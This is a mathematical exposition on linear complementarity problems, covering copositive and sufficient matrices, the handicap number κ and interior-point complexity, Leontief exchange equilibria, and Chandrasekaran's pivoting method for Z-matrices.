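The LCP that opened the report has M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and q = (−5, −6). At the starting point z = (5/2, 3), w = (3, 5/2) and z·w = 15. With ρ = 6, solving the linear system gives π ≈ (−0.26, −0.46). The product q·π ≈ 4.0 is far below 15, and p has length about 3.6. One step moves z to about (2.41, 2.94) and lowers ψ by 0.46, although the proof guarantees a decrease of only 1/16.

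**M copositive and q ≥ 0.** Replacing w by Mz + q gives

z·w − q·π = z·Mz + q·(z − π).

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so q·π can't exceed z·w. With M = [[1, 2], [2, 1]] and q = (1, 1), the method converges to z = 0. All entries of M are positive, though M isn't positive semidefinite. With q = (−1, −1), the same matrix gives the LCP from the section on P-matrices, which has three solutions, and the guarantee no longer applies.

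**M inverse copositive and M⁻¹q ≤ 0.** M is inverse copositive if it is invertible and M⁻¹ is copositive. Since z = M⁻¹w − M⁻¹q and q·π = (M⁻¹q)·(Mᵀπ),

z·w − q·π = w·M⁻¹w − (M⁻¹q)·(w + Mᵀπ).

The first term is nonnegative because M⁻¹ is copositive. In the second, M⁻¹q has no positive entry and w + Mᵀπ is positive, so subtracting their product can't make the result negative. For an instance, take

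```
M =  [ −1   2 ]      q =  [ −1 ]
     [  2  −1 ]           [ −1 ]
```

The inverse is [[1/3, 2/3], [2/3, 1/3]], and M⁻¹q = (−1, −1). The solution is z = (1, 1) with w = (0, 0).

If M is invertible, then w = Mz + q is equivalent to z = M⁻¹w − M⁻¹q, so LCP(M,q) is the same problem as LCP(M⁻¹, −M⁻¹q) with z and w exchanged. For arbitrary q, the LCP is therefore no easier for inverse copositive matrices than for invertible copositive ones.

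The class also contains LCPs outside these three cases. Ye's example has the slacks w₁ = z₁ − z₂ − 1 and w₂ = 2z₁ − 1, so

```
M =  [ 1  −1 ]      q =  [ −1 ]
     [ 2   0 ]           [ −1 ]
```

Here M is copositive but not positive semidefinite, q is negative, and M⁻¹ is not copositive. If the first two conditions hold for some π, then

z·w − q·π > (z₁ − 1)² + z₂(z₁ − 1).

At an interior point, w₁ > 0 makes z₁ larger than 1, so the right side is positive and the method can't stall. It converges to the only solution, z = (1, 0).

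### What is left to find

If q ≥ 0, then z = 0 solves the LCP whatever M is. If M⁻¹q ≤ 0, then z = −M⁻¹q with w = 0 solves it, whether or not M⁻¹ is copositive. In both cases we can write down a solution directly, so an interior-point method is useful only for finding a different one. Ye reports that the method usually converges to a nontrivial solution when there are several solutions.

Few of these LCPs have several solutions, though. Any solution with copositive M and q ≥ 0 satisfies

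0 = z·w = z·Mz + q·z,

so z·Mz and q·z are both zero. If M is strictly copositive, this leaves only z = 0. If every entry of q is positive, it also leaves only z = 0. A nontrivial solution can have positive coordinates only where q is zero. In the same way, if M⁻¹ is strictly copositive and M⁻¹q ≤ 0, the only solution is z = −M⁻¹q.

Take M = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and q = (0, 1), so that w₁ = z₂ and w₂ = z₁ + 1. Every z = (t, 0) with t ≥ 0 is a solution. The potential splits into two parts,

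ψ = 4 ln z₂ + [6 ln(2z₁ + 1) − ln(z₁(z₁ + 1))].

The first part drives z₂ to zero. The part in brackets grows without bound as z₁ approaches zero and is smallest at z₁ ≈ 0.11, so it pushes the method away from the trivial solution.

The result doesn't quite cover two-player games. The cost form has q = −e, and the payoff form has q = e but an M that can't be copositive. If M were copositive, the LCP with q = e would have only the zero solution, but equilibria are nonzero solutions.

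### Testing copositivity

The signs of M's entries often show that it is copositive, but testing copositivity is coNP-complete in general. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) credits this result to Murty and Kabadi (1987) and to Dickinson and Gijben (2014). A nonnegative x with x·Mx < 0 proves that M is not copositive, but finding such an x can be hard.

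A theorem that Motzkin and Straus published in 1965 gives a short proof. Let A be the adjacency matrix of a graph, with a one for each pair of vertices joined by an edge and zeros elsewhere. If the largest clique (a set of vertices that are all joined to each other) has k vertices, then the largest value of x·Ax over all lists of probabilities x is 1 − 1/k. Let E be the matrix of ones, so that x·Ex = 1 for every such x. Then the matrix

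(1 − 1/t)E − A

is copositive exactly when the graph has no clique with more than t vertices. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-complete.

For t = 2, the diagonal entries are 1/2, and the off-diagonal entries are −1/2 for an edge and 1/2 for a missing edge. For a triangle, x = (1, 1, 1) gives x·Mx = −3/2, so M is not copositive. If we remove the edge between the first and third vertices, x·Mx becomes ½(x₁ − x₂ + x₃)², which is never negative.

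The same question can be posed as an LCP. If M is symmetric and q = e, the LCP has a nonzero solution exactly when M is not copositive. If M is copositive, the only solution is z = 0. Otherwise, let x be a probability vector that minimizes x·Mx, and let −v be the minimum, with v > 0. Every entry of Mx is then at least −v, with equality wherever x_i > 0, so z = x/v is a nonzero solution. For the triangle, this solution is z = (2, 2, 2), with w = 0.

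*A Complete Semidefinite Algorithm for Detecting Copositive Matrices and Tensors* (2017) states that a symmetric n × n matrix M is copositive if and only if no principal submatrix has a negative eigenvalue with a positive eigenvector. This gives an exact test, but it may require checking all 2ⁿ − 1 principal submatrices. Testing is much easier if no off-diagonal entry is positive, because then M is copositive only if it is positive semidefinite. For such a matrix, replacing each coordinate of x by its absolute value can't increase x·Mx, so if x·Mx is negative for any x, it is also negative for some nonnegative x.

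### Economies with fixed proportions

Exchange economies lead to LCPs in which z = 0 is a solution but not an equilibrium. Suppose there are n traders and n goods, and trader j brings one unit of good j. Traders sell what they bring and spend the income. They have Leontief utilities, which means that they want goods in fixed proportions, like cups and saucers. Trader j needs f_ij units of good i for each unit of utility. Let F be the matrix of these needs, all positive, let p be the prices, and let u be the traders' utilities. In equilibrium,

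- each trader spends the whole income: u_j Σ_i f_ij p_i = p_j,
- no good runs short: Σ_j f_ij u_j ≤ 1 for every i,
- a good has price zero if some of it is left over.

Ye (2005), in *A Note on Exchange Market Equilibria with Leontief's Utility*, shows how to remove the prices from this problem. Some price is positive, so every trader's bundle has a positive cost, and u_j is positive exactly when p_j is. The leftover 1 − Σ_j f_ij u_j is therefore complementary to u_i, so u is a nonzero solution of LCP(−F, e), with w = e − Fu.

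Conversely, every nonzero solution gives an equilibrium. Trader j buys the share u_j f_ij of good i, and for each good with a positive price these shares add up to 1. Each trader's income must equal the trader's spending, so the prices must satisfy p_j = Σ_i (u_j f_ij)p_i. These are the equations for the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. They have a positive solution, unique up to scale, which we can compute by solving linear equations.

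In Ye's example, the three traders need these amounts of goods 1, 2 and 3 for each unit of utility:

- trader 1 needs 1, 1/2 and 1/2,
- trader 2 needs 1/2, 1 and 1,
- trader 3 needs 1/4, 1/5 and 1/5.

This economy has the following equilibria, with prices that add up to 1:

| Active traders | Utilities u | Prices p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (2/3, 2/3, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
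| 2 and 3 | (0, 1/2, 5/2) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| all | (7/15, 17/30, 1) | (140/460, 221/460, 99/460) |

Traders whose goods have price zero have no income and buy nothing, and the others trade among themselves.

LCP(−F, e) also describes the symmetric equilibria of the symmetric game with payoff matrix F, so these economies are as hard to solve as two-player games. Codenotti and colleagues give a direct translation for any game (A, B) with positive payoffs. Each row and each column becomes a trader. Row trader i wants only the column traders' goods, in the proportions of row i of B, and column trader j wants only the row traders' goods, in the proportions of column j of A. The equilibria of the game and of the economy correspond one-to-one, and a player uses a strategy exactly when the corresponding trader's good has a positive price. In the game with A = [[3, 1], [1, 2]] and B = [[2, 1], [1,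 3]], the mixed equilibrium gives the utilities (2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 2/5) and prices in the proportions 4 : 3 : 3 : 4.

If some needs are zero, an equilibrium may not exist, and Codenotti and colleagues prove that deciding whether one does is NP-hard. For each good j on a given list, they add a trader who wants only good j and brings a new good that nobody wants. The new good has price zero, so the trader has no income and would demand an unlimited amount of good j if it were also free. The enlarged economy therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original one has one in which all the listed goods have positive prices. By the translation from games, deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is at least as hard as Gilboa and Zemel's problem.

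The LCP formulation also depends on what the traders bring to the market. In Ye's example, if the three traders instead have equal fixed budgets of money, the price of the first good is 3(√3 − 1). If an LCP with rational data has a solution, it also has a rational solution, so no such LCP can describe this market.

### Symmetric needs and approximation

Suppose F is symmetric, so that trader j needs as much of good i as trader i needs of good j. Zhu, Dang and Ye (2012), in *A FPTAS for computing a symmetric Leontief competitive economy equilibrium*, prove that deciding whether LCP(−F, e) has a nonzero solution is NP-complete. When F can have entries of either sign, the connection with copositivity explains why, since such a solution exists exactly when −F is not copositive. If all entries of F are positive, a nonzero solution always exists, and the task is to find one.

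For this task, Zhu, Dang and Ye give a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), an algorithm that finds a solution with any given error ε > 0 in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε. Their scheme takes about (n⁴/ε) log log(1/ε) arithmetic operations. It approximates a quadratic program for which certain points satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions solve the LCP.

A cruder method shows why symmetry helps. Scale F so that its entries lie between 0 and 1, and let x be a list of probabilities. If every entry of Fx is at most x·Fx + ε, stop. Otherwise, pick an i for which (Fx)_i is larger, multiply x by 1 − ε/2, and add ε/2 to x_i. With t = ε/2, the value x·Fx changes by

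2t((Fx)_i − x·Fx) + t²(x·Fx − 2(Fx)_i + f_ii).

The first term is at least ε², and the second is at least −ε²/2, so x·Fx rises by at least ε²/2. Since x·Fx can't exceed 1, the method stops after at most 2/ε² steps. Dividing the final x by v = x·Fx gives utilities for which no good is short by more than ε/v. If F isn't symmetric, the average of (Fx)_i and (Fᵀx)_i replaces (Fx)_i in the formula, and x·Fx can fall because (Fᵀx)_i can be small.

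An approximate solution need not resemble an exact one. Let δ be one millionth and

```
F =  [  1     1 + δ  ]
     [ 1 + δ  1 + 3δ ]
```

If only the first trader is active, with u = (1, 0), the second good is short by one millionth of a unit, so this is a solution with error 10⁻⁶. But in the only exact equilibrium, the second trader is active and the first trader's good is free.

We could find an exact solution by making ε so small that the LCP's data determine which variables are zero. But that requires an ε of about 2^(−L), which makes 1/ε exponential in the input length. Each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the scheme's running time by about ten. For monotone LCPs, interior-point methods take time proportional to log(1/ε), so each further digit adds a fixed amount of time.

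*The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender, 2024) shows that an exact algorithm probably cannot close this gap. It studies symmetric games in which both players always receive the same payoff, which means that F is symmetric. Finding a symmetric equilibrium of such a game, either exactly or to within an error given in binary in the input, is CLS-complete. CLS is the intersection of PPAD and PLS, where PLS is the class of problems that ask for a local optimum reachable by repeated improvements. Researchers expect CLS to be smaller than PPAD, so these economies are probably easier than general two-player games but still not solvable exactly in polynomial time.

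Without symmetry, even the approximation scheme is unlikely to exist, because Huang and Teng (2006) prove in *On the Approximation and Smoothed Complexity of Leontief Market Equilibria* that Leontief economies have no FPTAS unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. For the case in which no trader needs more than κ times as much of one good as of another, Codenotti and colleagues give a quasipolynomial algorithm that adapts the sampling argument Lipton, Markakis and Mehta used for games. Some approximate equilibrium has only about κ² log n/ε² active traders, so solving one linear program for each group of that size is enough.

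## Sufficient matrices and the handicap number

Copositivity isn't enough for interior-point methods, because it only concerns nonnegative vectors, while the entries of a Newton step Δz can have either sign. But M doesn't have to be positive semidefinite either. The methods still work when Δz·MΔz is negative, as long as it isn't too negative. The handicap number κ measures how negative it can be.

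### The signs of the products

For any vector x, the products x_i(Mx)_i add up to x·Mx. Let S₊ be the sum of the positive products, and S₋ the sum of the negative ones with the minus signs removed. The handicap number κ is the smallest number, zero or larger, for which

(1 + 4κ)S₊ ≥ S₋ for every x.

If no number is large enough, κ is infinite. Since x·Mx = S₊ − S₋, κ is zero exactly when M is positive semidefinite.

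The P-matrix

```
M =  [ 1  −3 ]
     [ 0   1 ]
```

from the section on uniqueness has the products x₁(x₁ − 3x₂) and x₂². With x₂ = 1, the first product is lowest at x₁ = 3/2, where it equals −9/4, and the second is 1. So 1 + 4κ = 9/4 and κ = 5/16. With −a in place of −3, κ is a²/16 − 1/4 if a ≥ 2, and zero for positive a below 2.

If κ is finite and no product is positive, then S₊ = 0, so S₋ = 0 and all products are zero. This is column sufficiency, which makes the solution set of the LCP convex. But a column sufficient matrix can have an infinite κ. For example,

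```
M =  [ 0  1 ]
     [ 0  1 ]
```

has the products x₁x₂ and x₂². If neither is positive, then x₂ = 0 and both are zero, so M is column sufficient. But x = (−t, 1) gives −t and 1, and t can be as large as we like.

The transpose of this matrix is not column sufficient, since x = (2, −1) gives the products 0 and −1. We call M sufficient if both M and Mᵀ are column sufficient. Väliaho proved in 1996 that the sufficient matrices are exactly those with finite κ.

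E.-Nagy and Végh give a shorter proof, which also shows how κ can be infinite for a column sufficient matrix. Suppose all products are zero at a vector v, and moving from v in a direction u lowers some products and raises none, to first order. Then at v + εu, S₋ is proportional to ε but S₊ is at most proportional to ε², so S₋/S₊ grows without bound as ε shrinks. In the example, v = (1, 0) and u = (0, −1) give the products −ε and ε². They prove that if κ is infinite, either such a pair v, u exists or M is not column sufficient.

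The condition on Mᵀ also guarantees that solutions exist. At a minimum of z·w over the feasible region, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions gave

(z_i − u_i)(Mᵀ(z − u))_i = −z_i w_i − u_i s_i ≤ 0 for every i.

If Mᵀ is column sufficient, all these products are zero, so z_i w_i = 0 and z solves the LCP. An LCP with a sufficient matrix therefore has a solution whenever its linear inequalities do, and linear programming can decide whether they do. The example with infinite κ lacks this property. For q = (−1, 0), its slacks are w₁ = z₂ − 1 and w₂ = z₂. Any z ≥ 0 with z₂ ≥ 1 satisfies the inequalities, but then z₂w₂ = z₂² is positive, so the LCP has no solution.

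Columbano and colleagues note that the complementary cones of a sufficient matrix have disjoint interiors and together fill a convex cone. The LCP of a bimatrix game with several isolated equilibria therefore can't have a sufficient matrix.

### Between P-matrices and P0-matrices

Positive semidefinite matrices are sufficient because their κ is zero. P-matrices are sufficient because neither they nor their transposes reverse the sign of a nonzero vector. Some sufficient matrices belong to neither class. For example, if we add a row and a column of zeros to the two-by-two P-matrix above, κ is still 5/16, so the new matrix is sufficient. Its determinant is zero, so it is not a P-matrix, and it is not positive semidefinite either.

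A P0-matrix has no negative principal minors. Every sufficient matrix is a P0-matrix, because a negative principal minor would give a vector x for which some products x_i(Mx)_i are negative and none is positive. The converse fails, since [[0, 1], [0, 1]] is a P0-matrix with infinite κ. Symmetric P0-matrices are positive semidefinite, so κ is either zero or infinite for a symmetric matrix. In the Cournot market with falling marginal costs, κ jumps from zero to infinity when d passes 1.

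For P0-matrices, the LCP is already NP-hard, as Kojima, Megiddo, Noma and Yoshise showed in their 1991 book. A small gadget is enough to prove it. Let w₁ = z₂ and w₂ = 0. Complementarity then requires only that z₁ or z₂ be zero. Now add the slacks z₁ + z₂ − 1 and 1 − z₁ − z₂, paired with new variables s and t that appear in no row:

```
M =  [  0   1   0   0 ]      q =  [  0 ]
     [  0   0   0   0 ]           [  0 ]
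     [  1   1   0   0 ]           [ −1 ]
     [ −1  −1   0   0 ]           [  1 ]
```

The new slacks force z₁ + z₂ = 1, so (z₁, z₂) is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and z₁ acts as a binary variable. With many such variables, further rows of the same kind can impose any linear inequalities on them, which is enough to encode subset sum. Every principal minor of the resulting matrix is zero, because a principal submatrix that includes one of the new variables has a column of zeros, and any other is made up of triangular blocks with zeros on the diagonal.

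Adding any ε > 0 to the diagonal of a P0-matrix gives a P-matrix, but this does not show that the P-matrix problem is NP-hard. With ε added, the LCP above has the single solution z₁ = z₂ = t = 0 and s = 1/ε. As ε goes to 0, s grows without limit, and the solution does not approach either position of the switch.

### The 1991 method

Kojima and his co-authors extended the interior-point method from monotone LCPs to sufficient matrices. The dropped terms Δz_iΔw_i in a Newton step are exactly the products in the definition of κ, because Δw = MΔz. In the notation of the earlier proof, Δz_iΔw_i = a_i b_i with a_i + b_i = h_i. Two numbers with sum h_i have a product of at most h_i²/4, so the positive dropped terms add up to at most ¼ Σ h_i². By the definition of κ, the negative ones add up to at most (1 + 4κ) times as much. The total is therefore at most

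(½ + κ) Σ h_i²,

compared with ½ Σ h_i² for a monotone LCP.

Suppose the current point is at relative distance β from the central path and we lower μ by the fraction β/√n. Then Σ h_i² is about 4β²μ, so the dropped terms add up to at most about (2 + 4κ)β²μ. To keep the next point within distance β, β must be about 1/(2 + 4κ). So each iteration can lower μ only by a fraction of order 1/((1 + κ)√n), and the method takes O((1 + κ)√n·L) iterations.

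The enlarged problem that provides a starting point has the same κ as M. We don't need to know κ in advance. The version Ma and colleagues describe starts with the guess κ = 1. If a point moves too far from the path, or the final rounding fails, the guess was too low, so the algorithm doubles it and starts again. The last run dominates the total time.

If κ is bounded by a polynomial in the input length, the method runs in polynomial time. But de Klerk and E.-Nagy (2011) proved in *On the complexity of computing the handicap of a sufficient matrix* that κ can be exponential in the input length.

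### The Csizmadia matrix

Their example, named after Csizmadia, has ones on the diagonal, −1 everywhere below it and zeros above. For n = 4 it is

```
M =  [  1   0   0   0 ]
     [ −1   1   0   0 ]
     [ −1  −1   1   0 ]
     [ −1  −1  −1   1 ]
```

The vector x = (1, 1, 2, 2) gives Mx = (1, 0, 0, −2), so the products x_i(Mx)_i are 1, 0, 0 and −4. Therefore 1 + 4κ is at least 4.

For general n, let S be the sum of the coordinates before x_i, so the i-th product is x_i(x_i − S). Setting x_i = S makes this product zero and doubles the sum. If x₁ = 1 and we do this for every later coordinate except the last, the sum before the last coordinate is S = 2^(n−2). Setting the last coordinate to S/2 then gives the product −S²/4 = −4^(n−3), while the only positive product is x₁² = 1.

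No other vector gives a larger ratio. If we set x_i = tS with t between 0 and 1, the product adds t(1 − t)S² to S₋, and the sum grows to (1 + t)S. The best choice for the last coordinate is t = 1/2. Working backwards from there, t = 1 is best at every earlier step. Any other t makes the product positive, which raises S₊ by too much to increase the ratio. So for n ≥ 3,

κ = 4^(n−4) − 1/4.

E.-Nagy and Végh print 2^(2n) − 1/4 instead, but this can't be right for n = 3, because the matrix is then positive semidefinite and κ is zero. Both formulas grow by a factor of four with each added row. At n = 20, κ is about 4.3 billion, although every entry of the matrix is 0, 1 or −1.

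Back-substitution solves the LCP easily because the matrix is triangular. A large κ makes the bound for the interior-point method useless, but it doesn't mean the LCP is hard.

E.-Nagy and Végh also proved the first upper bound on κ, answering a question that de Klerk and E.-Nagy had left open. If M is sufficient and its entries take L bits, then κ < 2^O(nL). For a P-matrix, the proof starts with a vector x at which S₋/S₊ is largest, scaled so that its entries' absolute values sum to 1. The vectors y that are scaled in the same way, and for which y and My have the same signs as x and Mx, form a polytope. The vector x is a weighted average of at most n + 1 vertices of this polytope, at least one of which has weight 1/(n + 1) or more. Since M is a P-matrix, some product is positive at that vertex, and by Cramer's rule it is at least 2^(−O(nL)). S₊ therefore can't be much smaller than this at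 x, and S₋ is at most about 2^L. For other sufficient matrices, all products may be zero at a vertex, so the proof has to use combinations of two vertices.

### Choosing better units

Changing the units of the slacks doesn't change the solutions z, but it can change κ, because multiplying row i of M by d_i also multiplies the i-th product by d_i. Changing the units of z as well can't lower κ further, because multiplying row i and column i by the same number leaves κ unchanged. E.-Nagy and Végh define κ* as the infimum of κ over all row rescalings.

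As we saw, multiplying the second row of the two-by-two example by 3 makes it positive definite, so its κ* is zero. For the Csizmadia matrix, E.-Nagy and Végh divide row i by 2^(i−1) and multiply column i by the same number. With n = 4 this gives

```
[   1     0     0    0 ]
[ −1/2    1     0    0 ]
[ −1/4  −1/2    1    0 ]
[ −1/8  −1/4  −1/2   1 ]
```

In each row and in each column, the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries add up to less than 1, so the matrix is positive definite. We can get the same κ by changing only rows if we divide row i by 4^(i−1). At x = (1, 1, 2, 2), the products are then 1, 0, 0 and −1/16 instead of 1, 0, 0 and −4. A similar rescaling works for every triangular matrix with a positive diagonal.

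Rescaling doesn't always help. E.-Nagy and Végh consider the matrices

```
M =  [  1   α  −1 ]
     [ −1   1   α ]
     [  α  −1   1 ]
```

with α ≥ 3, all of which are P-matrices. At α = 3, x·Mx = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², so κ is zero. For larger α, let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be any row multipliers. They can't increase all the way round the cycle from d₁ to d₂ to d₃ and back to d₁, so at least one of d₁ ≥ d₂, d₂ ≥ d₃ and d₃ ≥ d₁ holds. If d₁ ≥ d₂, the vector (1, −1, 0) gives the products −(α − 1)d₁, 2d₂ and 0, so 1 + 4κ is at least (α − 1)/2. By symmetry, the other two cases give the same bound. So κ* ≥ (α − 3)/8, which is exponential in the number of bits needed to write α.

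An algorithm for sufficient matrices whose running time is polynomial in the input length and linear in κ* is the second main result of E.-Nagy and Végh. It does not need to know the best multipliers in advance. For any target τ, the multipliers d that give κ ≤ τ satisfy

(1 + 4τ) Σ₊ d_i x_i(Mx)_i + Σ₋ d_i x_i(Mx)_i ≥ 0 for every x,

where Σ₊ runs over the positive products and Σ₋ over the negative ones. Rescaling does not change the sign of any product, so each x gives one linear inequality in d. The suitable multipliers therefore form a convex set, which the ellipsoid method can search:

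1. Start with an ellipsoid large enough to contain suitable multipliers if there are any.
2. Rescale the LCP with the multipliers at the centre of the ellipsoid, and run the interior-point method with a limit on κ of about n²τ.
3. If the method fails, it produces a vector x that proves that κ is above the limit for these multipliers. The inequality for x rules out the centre and at least half of the ellipsoid. Enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and go back to step 2.
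4. If the ellipsoid becomes too small to contain suitable multipliers, double τ and start again.

The limit in step 2 is higher than τ because the best multipliers might be extremely large. E.-Nagy and Végh prove that if some multipliers achieve κ ≤ τ, then others with polynomially many digits achieve a κ of at most 8n²τ. They call the algorithm impractical because it runs a full interior-point method at every step of the ellipsoid method. Checking whether rescaling can make M positive semidefinite is simpler because it is a semidefinite program, which interior-point methods can solve to any precision.

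### From κ to its square root

For more than thirty years, every bound on the number of iterations for general sufficient matrices grew linearly with κ. Ma and colleagues reduced this to the square root. To lower μ by a constant factor, their method takes

O(min{√n(1 + κ), n^(9/8)√(1 + κ)})

iterations, and the total number is this bound times L + log(2 + κ). The second expression is smaller once κ exceeds about n^(5/4). The method uses ordinary Newton steps, and the improvement comes from measuring the distance to the central path differently in the proof.

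Let e_i = 1 − z_i w_i/μ be the relative error in coordinate i. With the variant of the Newton step that Ma and colleagues use, the relative changes Δz_i/z_i are the entries of He, where

H = (I + ZMZ/μ)⁻¹

and Z is the diagonal matrix with the entries of z. Each new error is the square of the corresponding entry of He. The length of He can be up to about √(1 + κ) times that of e, so if we measure errors by their ordinary length, we can only be sure that they shrink when they are below about 1/(1 + κ).

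For example, take the matrix with rows (1, −400) and (0, 1), for which κ is about 10,000. At a point where z₁ = z₂ = √μ,

```
H =  [ 1/2  100 ]
     [  0   1/2 ]
```

If both errors are 0.001, one step changes them to about 0.0101 and 0.00000025. The first error grows about tenfold because H multiplies the second error by 100 before adding it to the first coordinate. But the first error has no effect on the second, so this growth can't happen again. If H stayed the same, the next step would reduce the first error to about 0.000026.

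The growth disappears if we weight the second error by 100/8 = 12.5 to account for the harm it can do. The weighted length of the error vector is then about 0.0125 before the first step, 0.0101 after it and 0.00003 after the second.

This works for every sufficient matrix because large entries of H can't form a cycle. If an error in coordinate 1 greatly enlarged the one in coordinate 2, which in turn greatly enlarged the one in coordinate 1, no choice of weights could prevent this growth. But a theorem Siegfried Rump published in 1997 implies that, for a sufficient matrix, the geometric mean of the entries |H_ij| around any cycle is below 6, however large κ is. With an arrow from i to j for each entry H_ij, the weight of coordinate j is the largest product of the numbers |H_ij|/8 along any path that ends at j, or 1 if every such product is less than 1. After rescaling by these weights, every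 entry of H has absolute value at most 8.

In the weighted norm, the new error is at most a constant times n^(3/2) times the square of the old one. This bound does not depend on κ, which matters only when we lower μ. Lowering μ by a small fraction δ adds an error of about δ in every coordinate, and the weights can be as large as 4√(1 + κ), so δ has to be proportional to 1/√(1 + κ) instead of 1/(1 + κ). The simplest version of the argument gives a bound of about n²√(1 + κ) iterations. Ma and colleagues reduce n² to n^(9/8) by lowering μ faster and taking two Newton steps to correct the error each time.

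The algorithm never computes the weights. They depend on the current point, so the proof also has to show that they change slowly. Near the path, one step at most doubles them.

For the Csizmadia matrix with n = 20, κ is 4.3 billion and √(1 + κ) is about 65,500, but √(1 + κ) still doubles with each added row. The same method can replace the interior-point method inside the ellipsoid algorithm, whose running time then grows with √(1 + κ*), though with higher powers of n and L. If the dependence were on log(1 + κ) instead, the method would run in polynomial time for all sufficient matrices, because the upper bound of E.-Nagy and Végh implies that log κ is O(nL).

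### Recognising sufficient matrices and computing κ

Recognising P-matrices, P0-matrices and column sufficient matrices was already known to be coNP-complete, but the question was open for sufficient matrices until Ma and colleagues settled it. They proved that recognition is coNP-hard for every class that contains all P-matrices and only P0-matrices. Their proof converts any rational matrix M into a matrix that is a P-matrix if M is one, and is not even a P0-matrix otherwise. Testing whether the new matrix belongs to such a class therefore determines whether M is a P-matrix.

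In the one-by-one case, M is a number m, and we let N = (m − 1)/(m + 1). Then m is positive exactly when |N| < 1, and m = 0 gives N = −1. If we multiply N by a number slightly larger than 1 and transform back, a positive m stays positive, while m = 0 becomes slightly negative. For larger matrices, we let N = (M − I)(M + I)⁻¹ and replace |N| with the largest absolute value of a real eigenvalue that N can have after we flip the signs of some rows. Rump proved that this number is below 1 exactly when M is a P-matrix. If M is a rational P-matrix, the number is below 1 by at least a margin that we can write down with polynomially many digits, so we can choose a multiplier that keeps it below 1.

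We can try to solve an LCP without first checking whether M is sufficient. For an arbitrary rational M, the algorithm of Ma and colleagues either solves the LCP, proves that it has no solution, or proves that M is not sufficient. But if M is not sufficient, the guess for κ may have to rise to 2^O(nL) before the algorithm stops.

Computing κ is also hard, even for triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal. Väliaho's method in *Determining the handicap of a sufficient matrix* (1998) is still the best one known for the exact value, and it takes exponential time. Ma and colleagues show how to read off the maximum cut of a connected graph from κ. They use a matrix with one row for each edge, one for each vertex and one extra row:

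- for an edge between u and v, (Mx)_uv = x_uv + 2(x_u − x_v),
- for a vertex v, (Mx)_v = x_v + 2x₀,
- for the extra row, (Mx)₀ = x₀.

Set x₀ = 1, which gives the product 1. Put each vertex on one side of the cut by setting x_v to 0 or −2. Its product x_v(x_v + 2) is zero either way. An edge inside one side has the product x_uv², which we make zero by setting x_uv = 0. For an edge across the cut, 2(x_u − x_v) is 4 or −4, and the best choice of x_uv gives −4. So S₊ = 1, and S₋ is four times the number of edges across the cut. Ma and colleagues prove that no other x gives a larger ratio, so

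1 + 4κ = 4 × (the size of the largest cut).

For a triangle, the largest cut has two edges, so κ = 7/4.

An algorithm that approximates 1 + 4κ within some factor therefore approximates the size of the largest cut within the same factor. The best known polynomial-time algorithm for the largest cut, which Goemans and Williamson published in 1995, guarantees a cut at least 0.878 times as large as the best one. Ma and colleagues ruled out better approximations under the Unique Games Conjecture, but without it they could rule out only factors below 17/16. Two proofs from September 2026 in the *OpenAI Math Collection* remove the need to assume the conjecture. One proves it, and the other shows directly that improving on the ratio of Goemans and Williamson by any fixed amount is NP-hard. Approximating 1 + 4κ within any fixed factor below 1/0.878, or about 1.14, is therefore NP-hard.

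These matrices are triangular, so their LCPs are easy and κ* is zero. An interior-point method only needs κ up to a constant factor such as 2, and it can find a suitable guess by doubling. This result does not rule out approximating κ that closely. It is an open question whether even log(2 + κ) is hard to approximate, and the complexity of computing κ* is also open.

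## Z-matrices and other structures solved by combinatorial methods

Interior-point methods slow down as the handicap number κ grows, and they give no guarantee when it is infinite. Some LCPs with infinite κ are still easy, because we can work out which variables are positive from the signs of M's entries or the positions of its zeros. The number of steps then usually depends only on n, not on the input length L.

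### Z-matrices

A Z-matrix has no positive entries off the diagonal, so raising z_j can only lower the slacks w_i of the other coordinates. This happens in markets for goods that are used together. Suppose that one more unit of output lowers a firm's own price by 1 and raises the other firm's price by 1. Firm 1 would earn 3 on its first unit, and firm 2 would lose 1 on its first unit if firm 1 produced nothing. The equilibrium conditions are LCP(M,q) with

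```
M =  [  2  −1 ]      q =  [ −3 ]
     [ −1   2 ]           [  1 ]
```

In 1970 R. Chandrasekaran published a method for LCPs of this kind. It keeps a set S of active indices, whose slacks are zero.

1. Start with S empty, so that z = 0 and w = q.
2. If no slack is negative, stop. The current z solves the LCP.
3. Otherwise, pick any index t with w_t < 0. Raise z_t until w_t reaches zero, adjusting the active variables so that their slacks stay at zero. Add t to S and go back to step 2.
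4. If w_t never reaches zero, stop. The LCP has no solution.

In the example, only w₁ is negative at the start, so firm 1 enters and produces 3/2. This lowers w₂ from 1 to −1/2, so firm 2 can now earn 1/2 on its first unit. Firm 2 then enters in the second and last pivot. Setting both slacks to zero gives z = (5/3, 1/3), so firm 1's output rises from 3/2 to 5/3.

An active variable never falls. Raising z_t lowers the slacks of the active indices or leaves them unchanged, so we have to raise the active variables to bring those slacks back to zero. If m holds the entries of column t in the rows of S, the active variables change by −M_S⁻¹m for each unit of z_t. No entry of m is positive, so this change is nonnegative if M_S⁻¹ has no negative entry.

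When S has a single index, M_S⁻¹ has no negative entries, because the method adds that index only if its diagonal entry is positive. Suppose the same is true for some larger S, and let c be the rate at which w_t rises with z_t once the active variables have adjusted. The method adds t only if c > 0. The inverse of the enlarged matrix then has no negative entries either, because it is built by adding and multiplying M_S⁻¹, 1/c, the nonnegative vector −M_S⁻¹m and its nonnegative counterpart for row t.

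An index that has entered therefore never has to leave, so n pivots are enough. Each pivot takes about n² operations, for a total of O(n³). *Polynomially Bounded Algorithms for Some Classes of LCPs* notes that the data need not be rational.

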